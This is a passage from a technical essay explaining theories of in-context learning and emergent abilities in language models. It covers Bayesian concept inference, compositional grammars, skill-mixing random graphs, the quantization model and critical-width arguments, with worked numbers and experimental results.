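Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden Markov model generates each document. The model moves through a chain of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before, and every state emits a token that the reader sees. In a biography, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. The concept θ sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To produce a document, the process first draws a concept with probability q(θ) and then runs the chain. The pretraining distribution q is therefore a mixture of hidden Markov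 models, one for each concept.

To make a prompt, by contrast, someone picks a concept θ* and generates n short examples from it, independently of one another. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer and the rest the input. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples, and a test input x with no answer comes at the end.

The text within each example follows the concept θ*, but the transitions between examples don't. In a biography, "German" may well be followed by "physicist", but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". The whole prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one. This is the main technical difficulty, because the standard theorems on Bayesian learning assume that the data come from a distribution included in the learner's prior.

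### Why the wrong concepts drop out

Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, so that p = q. Its prediction for the answer y is then an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Write Sₙ for the n examples with their delimiters. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\,q(y\mid S_n,x,\theta),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{q(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{q(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

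The quantity rₙ(θ) compares how well θ and θ* account for the prompt, per example. For the true concept it is zero, so the exponential factor is always 1. If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative number for a wrong concept, that concept's factor shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. If the number is −0.5, the factor after 20 examples is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Even a concept that was a hundred times more common than θ* in the training data would then carry less than half a percent of the weight of θ*. With enough examples, the terms for the wrong concepts become negligible, and the model answers as if it had been told the concept.

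It remains to show that rₙ(θ) does become negative. If the examples were separate documents this would be easy, since rₙ would approach the average log-ratio for a single example, which is minus the KL divergence between the two concepts' distributions. In a prompt the examples follow one another, so under q each depends on those before it. The delimiter breaks most of this dependence. Only a few special hidden states can emit it, and Xie and colleagues assume bounds on how readily each concept enters those states. The probability of the prompt then splits into a product over examples, apart from a bounded error for each join. After some algebra they get

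$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta)\;<\;-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;+\;\eta_{\text{start}}+\eta_{\text{delim}}$$

KLⱼ is the average evidence against θ in the j-th token of an example. The term η_start allows for examples that begin in a way that is unusual for θ*, and η_delim allows for the unnatural joins. The right-hand side is negative when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\eta_{\text{start}}+\eta_{\text{delim}}$$

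The distinguishability condition requires each example to provide more evidence against every wrong concept than the prompt's unusual format can cancel. If it holds, the model's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the number of examples grows.

The length of the examples matters as much as their number. If each token carries 0.3 nats of evidence and the two error terms add up to 2 nats, examples of five tokens supply only 1.5 nats and fail the condition, while examples of ten tokens supply 3 nats and meet it. More examples of five tokens wouldn't help, since each one adds another join. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the error terms are worst-case allowances. A concept may also fail it because it is very similar to θ*, but then confusing the two does little harm. For such cases Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the remaining excess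 error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

They also tested the idea on GPT-3, with a task that asks for the last word of a passage. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy, and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, so lengthening the prompt without adding information didn't help. Ten different short examples did best, at 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small and reported without error bars.

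### An artificial language with five concepts

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, an artificial dataset in which every hidden cause is known. Each hidden state consists of an entity (such as Einstein) and a property (such as nationality), and the pair picks out a token from a table of ten entities by ten properties. A concept is the set of probabilities for moving from one property to the next. Entities change slowly, so several tokens in a row tend to concern the same one. The training data consist of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, drawn from five equally common concepts. Prompts had up to 64 examples, each three, five, eight or ten tokens long. The researchers counted the most probable answer under the true concept as correct, so a predictor using that concept could score 100%.

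Transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, both became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. The results are averages over five training runs.

This happened although GINC doesn't fit the theorem perfectly. All the examples within a prompt begin with the same property, which may violate one of the assumptions. The allowance for starts, η_start, is also large, at about 4.6 nats for every example, because GINC has 100 hidden states that are about equally likely at the start of a document. The theorem's condition is evidently stricter than necessary, so a prompt that fails it may still work.

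Three further experiments with a four-layer transformer changed the concepts in the training data or the prompts. When the training data contained a single concept, accuracy no longer rose with the number of examples. In-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, so varied data alone isn't enough. It failed again when the model had trained on the usual five concepts but the prompts came from five new ones.

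The last result follows from the theory, since Bayes' rule can't give weight to a concept that has no prior probability. If large language models can learn mappings that were absent from their training data, they must be doing more than selecting a known concept, and the theory doesn't explain what. But a model trained on GINC has only five concepts to tell apart and little need to learn anything more general, so its failure doesn't show that models trained on richer text would fail in the same way.

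Two other findings fit the theory less well. When the researchers tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In the theory, reordering independent examples changes only the joins between them, so the evidence about the concept should stay nearly the same. Such large differences suggest that the trained model differed noticeably from the exact one. In a variant of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format disrupts the model's predictions at first. GPT-3 shows both patterns on some real tasks.

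### Larger models with the same loss

The experiments on model size are the most relevant to emergent abilities. This table gives accuracy, with 95% intervals, for prompts containing 64 examples of ten tokens each. The validation loss, which is the pretraining loss on held-out documents, is in brackets.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
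| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 ± 5.7 (1.50) | 67.4 ± 4.7 (1.59) | 92.8 ± 1.9 (1.45) |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 ± 7.1 (1.33) | 84.6 ± 3.0 (1.42) | 98.4 ± 0.4 (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 ± 3.4 (1.33) | 88.7 ± 1.6 (1.43) | 98.1 ± 0.5 (1.28) |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 ± 1.1 (1.35) | 95.8 ± 1.5 (1.44) | 99.2 ± 1.1 (1.31) |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, because each token then reveals more about the hidden state behind it.

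Xie and colleagues point out that, with a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have the same loss to two decimal places, but the larger one is 3.5 points more accurate. They think this suggests that size can improve in-context learning in a way that the loss doesn't capture. The evidence is weak, because the larger model's accuracy interval (81.3 to 88.1) lies entirely inside the smaller one's (74.1 to 88.3), and the two models were trained with different learning-rate schedules. With a vocabulary of 100, the gain is better supported, since the intervals barely overlap and the larger model's loss is slightly worse. With a vocabulary of 150, the gain disappears, but both models are close to the maximum accuracy.

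The LSTM results indicate that a model's architecture can matter more than its size or loss. The LSTM has about a quarter of the parameters of the 16-layer transformer and a slightly higher loss, but it is far more accurate at the two smaller vocabularies. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM, which carries a state forward from token to token, resembles the process that generated the data.

The four-layer transformer probably scored poorly largely because it trained too briefly. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on new GINC data but gave every model the same amount of computation, so small models made more passes over the data. A four-layer model then reached a loss of 1.333, compared with 1.330 for a 16-layer model. When they gave all models the same number of training steps, as Xie and colleagues had, the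 small ones had not finished learning.

Xie and colleagues found that their transformers needed at least three layers to learn in context. The three-layer model's average loss was 1.341, only slightly lower than the two-layer model's 1.348. A loss of about 1.35 doesn't rule out in-context learning, however, since their LSTM did it very well at that level.

Two models that had both learned q exactly would perform identically at in-context learning, because it uses only a model's output probabilities, and q fixes those for every prompt, whatever the model's size. Any difference between two models with the same loss must therefore come from errors in fitting q. Average loss can hide such errors, as it can with three-digit sums, because text with unnatural joins between examples is rare in training.

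Xie and colleagues did not explain why a larger model should make fewer of these errors. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) may help explain it. The paper found that among models with nearly equal pre-training loss, larger ones did better after further training on a new task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which, among equally good solutions, tends towards "flat" ones, where small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. But their tests relied on the models' internal representations, which can differ even when the outputs agree, so the explanation doesn't directly apply to in-context learning. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) proposes that spare parameters make it easier for training to find the right solution. In its experiments, a different kind of sequence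 model trained on GINC formed a separate sub-network for each of the five concepts.

### Does ambiguity multiply across examples?

The theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns an unlimited number of examples. Jiang makes the more specific claim that the error falls exponentially from the first example. In Jiang's version, a prompt consists of an instruction x, m examples with inputs iₖ and outputs oₖ, and a new input iₘ₊₁. All of these express the same intention θ*.

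For an unambiguous language, Jiang proves that an exact model answers precisely as if it knew θ*. The instruction alone determines the intention, so this holds with any number of examples, including none. The result is correct given the shared intention, but it implies that the examples have no effect on the answer. Real models usually improve with more examples, so the ambiguous case matters more.

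There Jiang first claims that two independent messages with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂ have a joint ambiguity of only ε₁ε₂. Applied to a whole prompt, the claim becomes

$$\big|\,p(y\mid x,i_1,o_1,\dots,i_m,o_m,i_{m+1})-q(y\mid i_{m+1},\theta_*)\,\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon(x)\,\varepsilon(i_{m+1})\prod_{k=1}^{m}\varepsilon(i_k,o_k)\;\le\;\varepsilon_0^{\,m+2}$$

where ε₀ is the largest ambiguity of any part. With ε₀ = 0.2 and three examples, the bound would be 0.0003.

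The proof contains a mistake. To find the probability that both messages came from some wrong intention λ, Jiang writes

$$\frac{q(x_1,\lambda)\,q(x_2,\lambda)}{q(x_1)\,q(x_2)}$$

The numerator counts the prior probability q(λ) twice, even though a single writer chose one intention and wrote both messages. Because that shared intention links the messages, the denominator is also wrong to treat them as independent. The calculation would be right for two strangers who chose their intentions separately and happened to choose the same one.

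The correct calculation starts with the prior odds and multiplies in the evidence from each message:

$$\frac{q(\lambda\mid x_1,x_2)}{q(\theta_*\mid x_1,x_2)}=\frac{q(\lambda)}{q(\theta_*)}\cdot\frac{q(x_1\mid\lambda)}{q(x_1\mid\theta_*)}\cdot\frac{q(x_2\mid\lambda)}{q(x_2\mid\theta_*)}$$

If two intentions are equally likely beforehand and two messages each leave an ambiguity of 0.1, each message alone makes the odds against the wrong intention 9 to 1. Together, the messages make the odds 81 to 1, so the joint ambiguity is 1/82, or about 0.012. Jiang's formula gives 0.01, which is slightly too low.

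Now suppose the true intention has a prior probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.1, and each message is equally likely under both. Each message again has an ambiguity of 0.1, but here it comes entirely from the prior. Further messages add no information, so the ambiguity stays at 0.1. Jiang's formula would put it at 0.01 after two messages and 0.001 after three.

Messages can even increase ambiguity. "The chicken is ready to eat" had an ambiguity of 0.18 for someone who meant dinner, because the wording was twice as likely to come from someone with a hungry chicken. A second, equally misleading message would raise the ambiguity to 0.31, whereas Jiang's formula gives 0.03.

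All three problems arise because ε mixes the prior with the evidence, and only the evidence accumulates. Tutunov and colleagues' later bound avoids this mistake because, for prior odds of nine to one, its limit of 0.1 is just low enough to exclude the uninformative messages.

Decay can still be exponential, but only if the messages are informative. On average, a message written under θ* shifts the log-odds against λ by the KL divergence between the message distributions under θ* and λ. After m messages, the odds in favour of λ have typically been multiplied by e raised to −m times that divergence. This is Xie and colleagues' result without the allowance for joins. It also fits Arora and colleagues' experiments, in which models generally learned faster per example when the GINC examples were longer and so carried more evidence.

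Jiang also ran a simulation in which prompts contained several messages with the same intention. For the ambiguous languages, the gap between the model's predictions and the ideal ones narrowed as messages were added. This result supports the direction of the claim but can't support the exponential rate. In Jiang's artificial language, any number of earlier messages leaves two possible intentions for the next one, and only the opening of that next message could decide between them. More generally, an exact model gives a shared intention only as much probability as its training text supports. The proof avoids this problem by considering only cases where all the intentions are the same.

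### Guarantees for finite prompts and imperfect models

Xie and colleagues' theory requires unlimited examples and a perfectly fitted model. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) remove both requirements in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They also drop the hidden Markov models and let the training text be a mixture of almost any set of tasks. They prove that, with enough training documents and prompt examples, the error can be made as close as desired to the best possible, with any chosen probability short of certainty. The numbers of documents and examples needed grow only polynomially as these demands become stricter.

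The proof again centers on the probability of the prompt under a wrong task divided by its probability under the right one. This ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of examples and with the KL divergence between the tasks. Randomly flipping the labels in the examples doesn't change this, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. Wies and colleagues connect this result with experiments in which random labels hardly hurt real models' performance.

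Wies and colleagues account for imperfect training by comparing the best answer's lead over the next best with the model's error in estimating probabilities. If the lead is more than eight times the error, the model picks the best answer when given enough examples. If the lead is smaller, choosing the wrong answer reduces accuracy only slightly. For instance, a lead of 0.2 requires an error below 0.025. This is a version of the threshold argument that Jiang's theory left out, but Wies and colleagues don't use it to explain emergence, and they identify the role of model size as an open question.

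Their assumptions, which they call mild, are demanding. The model's error must be small after every possible sequence of tokens, even ones that almost never occur, and low average loss doesn't guarantee this. The text on either side of a line break must be nearly independent once the task is known. If it is independent only to within about 10%, the theorem requires the best answer to lead by at least 0.76. The tasks must also be very easy to tell apart. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the proof requires a KL divergence of at least 87 nats between any two tasks, which is impossible with examples of eight tokens or fewer. As with GINC, in-context learning may well work far outside these limits, but the theorem doesn't explain why it works for the short examples that people actually use.

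### Concepts built from parts

In Wies and colleagues' theory, the model still selects from tasks that occurred in training. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the list of tasks with a grammar. They describe text as produced by combining operations, such as naming a country's capital, converting a unit or repeating something for each item in a list. The model infers which combination produced the prompt, and that combination can be new even if each operation is familiar. Mao and colleagues therefore classify the theory in their survey under both recognition and learning.

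The inference is still Bayesian. Each combination has a description length D, the number of steps in the grammar needed to build it, and longer descriptions have lower prior probability. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals could be a random string of words or the result of applying one short rule repeatedly. The second explanation has a much shorter description, so a good predictor gives it a higher probability and continues the pattern.

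For a task φ and prompts that grow to n examples, Hahn and Goyal prove that the total number of errors made along the way is at most of the order of

$$R_n + D[\tau_\phi]$$

where τ_φ is the combination of operations that expresses φ, and Rₙ is the extra cost of describing n repetitions instead of one. The reasoning resembles a budget. Whenever an exact predictor gets an answer wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, which costs it at least 0.69 nats. The rule that generated the prompt puts a ceiling on the total cost. If the ceiling is 14 nats, the predictor can make at most 20 errors, however long the prompt becomes. So as long as Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero, and more complicated tasks need more examples.

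The older theory also assumes repetition in the training data. Each GINC document keeps to one concept throughout, so text of the same kind about different entities appears side by side. Hahn and Goyal argue that concept selection works in GINC only because of this. In their own experiments, removing loops from the training data made in-context learning impossible.

Those experiments used an artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions that map one object to another. The researchers generated several kinds of training data, 500 million tokens of each, and trained transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters. The test tasks ranged from applying one function to finding the object that links two others. Models trained on data modelled closely on GINC, with five hidden Markov models, couldn't do any of the tasks. Models trained on lists of inputs and outputs learned only to apply single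 functions. Models trained on text from a small grammar with loops and variables did best. They were nearly perfect on the simple tasks and beat chance on every group of tasks.

This shows that a short list of concepts is of little use when the tasks vary. It is consistent with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose prompts only required more text of a kind seen in training. The grammar-trained models could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same document, with little loss of accuracy on most tasks. When the task was to apply one of these functions to the result of the other, even the largest model failed when it answered directly, but the smallest succeeded if it wrote down the intermediate object first.

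Hahn and Goyal also report sharp gains during training. Accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance for a while, then rose suddenly and levelled off, at different times for different tasks, while the pretraining loss fell smoothly. Inside a model with 21 million parameters, they could decode which functions related nearby objects. Decoding accuracy rose rapidly after about 70 million tokens, around the same time as accuracy on many of the tasks. This suggests the model had begun to represent the structure of the text, which many tasks require but which contributes only a little to the average loss.

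These jumps occurred as a single model saw more data. The evidence on model size is thinner because there were only four sizes. Larger models gained little on tasks with short definitions, where smaller models already did well, and gained a lot on tasks with long definitions. The theorem also ranks tasks with longer definitions as harder, but it describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data, for which a harder task needs more examples in the prompt, not more parameters. It therefore can't predict how large a model must be, or how long it must train, before a given task appears. Hahn and Goyal leave finite models to future work.

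## The view that abilities arrive skill by skill, the rare ones last

In Hahn and Goyal's experiments, different tasks became possible at different points in training while the average loss fell smoothly. Another group of theories starts from this pattern and treats the hidden causes of text as many separate skills, such as adding numbers or working out what a pronoun refers to. On this view, a larger model does better because it has learned more skills.

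### What a low average loss guarantees about one task

Suppose that every token belongs to exactly one task, that task k makes up a share πₖ of all tokens, and that Δₖ is the model's excess loss on that task. The overall excess loss is then a weighted average:

$$\Delta=\sum_k \pi_k\,\Delta_k$$

Excess loss is never negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. Therefore

$$\Delta_k\le\frac{\Delta}{\pi_k}$$

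The earlier figure of 20 nats for three-digit sums is this bound, 0.02 divided by 0.001. A bound this high doesn't show that the model can add, since a model that picks one of ten digits at random has an excess loss of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Ruling out such guessing would take an average excess loss below 0.0023, which by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would require nearly three quadrillion parameters, even with unlimited data.

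GPT-3 began to solve such sums at 13 billion parameters. So models learn some rare tasks long before their average loss is low enough to guarantee that they have, and a theory of emergence has to explain how the remaining errors are distributed across tasks.

### Skills mixed at random in every text

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that ordinary text mixes skills in a way that keeps errors from concentrating in a few of them. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To tell who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns, the word "because", and how councils and demonstrators behave. A model evenly split between the two groups has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is excess loss because a reader has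 no doubt about the answer. Arora and Goyal assume that every text comes with multiple-choice questions such as who "they" are, and that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on text.

In their theory, each text requires m skills, picked at random from a long list. Drawing a line from each text to its skills gives a random graph. A model's competence at a skill is the fraction of that skill's texts whose questions it answers correctly. A text counts as a mistake if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5, so a model with an average loss of δ makes mistakes on at most a fraction f = 2δ of the texts.

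Since nobody knows which texts these are, Arora and Goyal consider the worst case. With T texts, there are about 2^{H(f)T} ways to choose the mistaken ones, where H(f) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability f. The mistaken texts have mfT lines between them. The chance that a share x of these lines leads to one particular fraction a of the skills is about 2^{−mfT·KL(x‖a)}, where KL(x‖a) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins with probabilities x and a. No choice of mistaken texts is then likely to produce such a pile-up if

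$$H(f)\;<\;m\,f\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,a)$$

In that case, at least a fraction 1 − a of the skills have an error rate of no more than xf/a.

If each text needs eight skills, for example, and the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of about 17% or less. Averaging alone gives a limit of 25%, because the error rates of all the skills must average 5%, and the random mixing of skills lowers that limit to about 17%. With mistakes on 10% of texts, the limit with random mixing is 31%, or 24% if each text needs 16 skills. Arora and Goyal infer that more complex text should teach skills more effectively for the same loss.

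For real models the guarantee is weak. Chinchilla's excess loss of about 0.25 allows mistakes on half of all texts. With eight skills per text, the theorem then ensures only that half of the skills have error rates below 79%. The guarantee is even weaker for rare skills, because the theorem weights each skill by how often text uses it. A guarantee for "80% of the skills" therefore covers 80% of their uses, and a model could fail completely at a skill that accounts for one use in a thousand without violating it. Arora and Goyal do expect more common skills to become reliable first, but their theory doesn't predict how quickly any particular kind of text improves.

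#### Combinations of skills

Their more surprising result is that if scaling up halves a model's loss, the model has the same guaranteed competence at pairs of skills that it used to have at single skills. The argument joins the texts in pairs. A joined text has twice the average loss, since a mistake in either half counts, and it uses twice as many skills. If each original text uses eight skills, the 16 skills of a joined text can be treated as eight pairs. Halving the loss then brings the average loss on joined texts back to the original level, so the pairs meet the same condition that single skills met before.

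Halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. After three such steps, the guarantee extends to groups of eight. Arora and Goyal give the example of a model that is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should handle most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so no training text could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

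The theorem doesn't explain how a model learns to handle combinations of skills that were absent from its training text. It assumes the scaling law, which researchers measure on text held out from training. If most of that held-out text contains new combinations, a low loss on it already implies that the model can handle them. The theorem also doesn't imply a sudden change, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

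*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a sharp change from a different random graph, in which lines join skills to one another. A model can combine two skills if a chain of lines connects them. When skills average fewer than one line each, they form only small, separate groups. Above one, a single large group forms, which holds 58% of the skills at 1.5 lines each and 94% at three. If a task needs four skills, the chance that all four are in the large group rises from 12% to 78% over the same range. The rise is smoother for a task whose parts need skills of different levels. Locating the jump for a real task would require knowing which skills it needs and how densely training has connected them.

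### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), a team that included Arora and Goyal, tested in *Skill-Mix* whether chatbots can combine skills on request. They chose 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt asked for a short text on a random topic that used several random skills. The limit was one sentence fewer than the number of skills. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples of its grading. The table gives the percentage of combinations on which each model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts.

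| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

The three LLaMA-2 models are the best test of the effect of size because they share training data and methods. When the task was to combine two skills, larger models did better, as the theory predicts. With three or four skills, the 70-billion-parameter model scored no higher than the 13-billion-parameter one, although all these scores are close to zero. Across model families, size was a poor guide to performance, and Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a model with 70 billion. All-or-nothing marking also makes the decline with more skills look steeper than it is. When individual skills counted only if the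 rest of the answer was also right, the share GPT-4 used correctly fell only from 96% to 84%.

The researchers repeated the test without the 17 most common skills, and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it. GPT-4 scored 12% with five skills, compared with 24% when they applied the same naming rule but kept the common skills. This fits the prediction that more common skills become reliable first. With two, three or four skills, however, removing the common ones didn't lower GPT-4's score.

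Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4's training data could have contained. That data is unpublished, so they used a large public collection of web text instead and calculated that at most about 7% of the combinations of five uncommon skills and a topic would appear in it. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the team checked only for pairs.

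Smaller models don't easily learn this ability from examples. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports on two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after further training on texts that combined up to three skills. When asked to combine five uncommon skills held out from that training, they earned full marks 2% to 3% of the time. The paper suggests that training on examples that combine more skills would help.

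### Skills learned one at a time, in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, begin with the opposite simplification. They suppose that each prediction depends on a single skill or piece of knowledge, which a model has either learned or not. They call these units quanta. Training picks up the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the k-th one follows a power law:

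$$p_k\;\propto\;k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

A model that has learned the first n quanta has excess loss only on text that requires the remaining quanta. If each missing quantum adds the same amount of loss whenever it is needed, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all k greater than n, which is roughly proportional to n^{−α}. Each new quantum suddenly improves the model on a small part of the text, but the average over thousands of quanta is a smooth curve.

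This gives both penalties in the scaling law. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can hold n = N/C of them, and the excess loss is proportional to N^{−α}. If a model needs τ examples to learn a quantum, the last one it can learn from D tokens satisfies Dpₙ = τ. Then n is proportional to D^{1/(1+α)}, and the excess loss to D^{−α/(1+α)}. Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and they measured 0.28. Michaud and colleagues consider the exponents from different studies too inconsistent to support or refute the theory.

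The researchers built an artificial problem that satisfies their assumptions. Each input was a string of bits, one of which marked which of 500 subtasks applied. The answer depended on whether the sum of three particular bits out of a hundred was odd or even, with a different three for each subtask. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. As they increased the number of neurons from 10 to 500, or the amount of data from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the average loss fell along a nearly straight power law. Individual subtasks went from unlearned to learned at a certain scale, roughly from most to least frequent. The exponents didn't always match the predicted ones, partly because the networks learned many rare subtasks sooner than the theory allows.

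#### Does natural text behave this way?

The pattern was less clear in natural language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for models in the Pythia family, a set of open models trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting the latter tokens draws on many quanta. That suggestion makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual decline to many. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

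To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed the gradient for each, the direction in which a training step on that token would change the parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the loss curve of the Pythia models implied −1.08 and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent would imply −1.34. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the measured slope is consistent with both, and the test is too imprecise to provide much evidence.

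Stronger evidence for hidden steps came three years later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens of a fixed test text. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training and flattened out again. The loss on a given token fell at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds. It fell early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and they could reconstruct the slope of the average loss curve from the distribution of these times. The reconstruction also worked across more than 110 runs in which they varied the amount of data or the number of parameters, up to 6 billion. They made the loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to text that was due to be learned next.

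Wang and colleagues fitted each token's history with a curve that has only one main drop, so the method can't reveal how many skills a token needs. Their results do show that average loss can fall smoothly while particular predictions improve abruptly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), which reviews this line of research, cites a similar finding that sudden improvements on groups of related examples disappear in the average.

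Frequency may not be the only thing that sets the order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise the quantization model for treating skills as independent. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks throughout training. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The models mostly learned chained tasks after the simple tasks they combined. This suggests that some skills depend on others, although chained tasks may also be rarer in text. The order was no longer consistent across models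 when the researchers measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score.

#### Two separate limits

In the quantization model, data and parameters limit learning separately. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates this as a procedure. The learner lists every task that occurs often enough in its D training tokens, ranks the tasks by frequency, and allocates parameters to each in turn until all N are used. The paper also notes that some architectures can't express certain tasks, however many parameters they have. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that reading the same text repeatedly doesn't supply new rare skills, so a bigger model helps only if there is enough distinct text to make use of its extra capacity.

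A language model with unlimited data therefore stops improving once all its parameters are in use. But the quantization model simply assumes that each skill takes a fixed number of parameters and that the language model learns skills in the best order. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks also learn more from the same data, an effect their model leaves out.

### Why a small network may never learn a rare task

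In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) try to explain how this competition for parameters works. They first point out that the scaling law implies a limit on small models. With unlimited data, the data penalty vanishes but the parameter penalty stays. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's average loss, however much text it was trained on. The law might not hold for such large amounts of data, and it doesn't show what the small model would be missing.

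They analysed a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the examples. Solving it requires several features, which are directions in the input that the network has to pick out. Learning the j-th feature of task k reduces the loss on that task by λₖ,ⱼ, the feature's strength. All the tasks share a single layer of N neurons, which can hold N features. N is the network's width.

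Learning one feature lowers the average loss by its strength times the frequency of its task. Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility:

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

They prove that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. A task's features can have low utility because the task is rare, which makes πₖ small, or because it is complex, which spreads its signal over many features, each with a small λₖ,ⱼ.

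Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The utilities for the common task are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks it fifth overall. A network with four neurons therefore learns four features of the common task and none of the rare one, even though a single neuron could represent the rare task's main feature. The network first learns that feature at a width of five neurons, which is called the critical width.

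More data from the same mixture wouldn't change this, because the ranking describes the best solution for the mixture as a whole. But if the rare task made up a quarter of the examples, its main feature would have a utility of 0.25, second only to the common task's main feature, and the critical width would be two.

In simulations with 32 tasks, the loss on each task matched the predictions, and training ten times longer didn't improve it. When the tasks differed in complexity as well as frequency, some features of rare tasks had a higher utility than the weaker features of more common tasks, and the networks learned those rare-task features first.

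#### How frequent tasks erase rare ones

The ranking explains where training ends up, but not what happens to a rare example when a small network meets one. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that can point towards a common task, a rare task or somewhere in between. A rare example turns it slightly towards the rare task. Every common example turns it back, and multiplies the remaining angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of a training step. After G common examples, the fraction of the angle left is roughly

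$$e^{-2\eta G}$$

With η = 0.01, the neuron retains 14% of its progress on the rare task after 100 common examples and 0.25% after 300. If the next rare example comes only after those 300, the neuron has to relearn the task almost from scratch. With two neurons, each can learn a different task, so the common examples no longer erase progress on the rare one.

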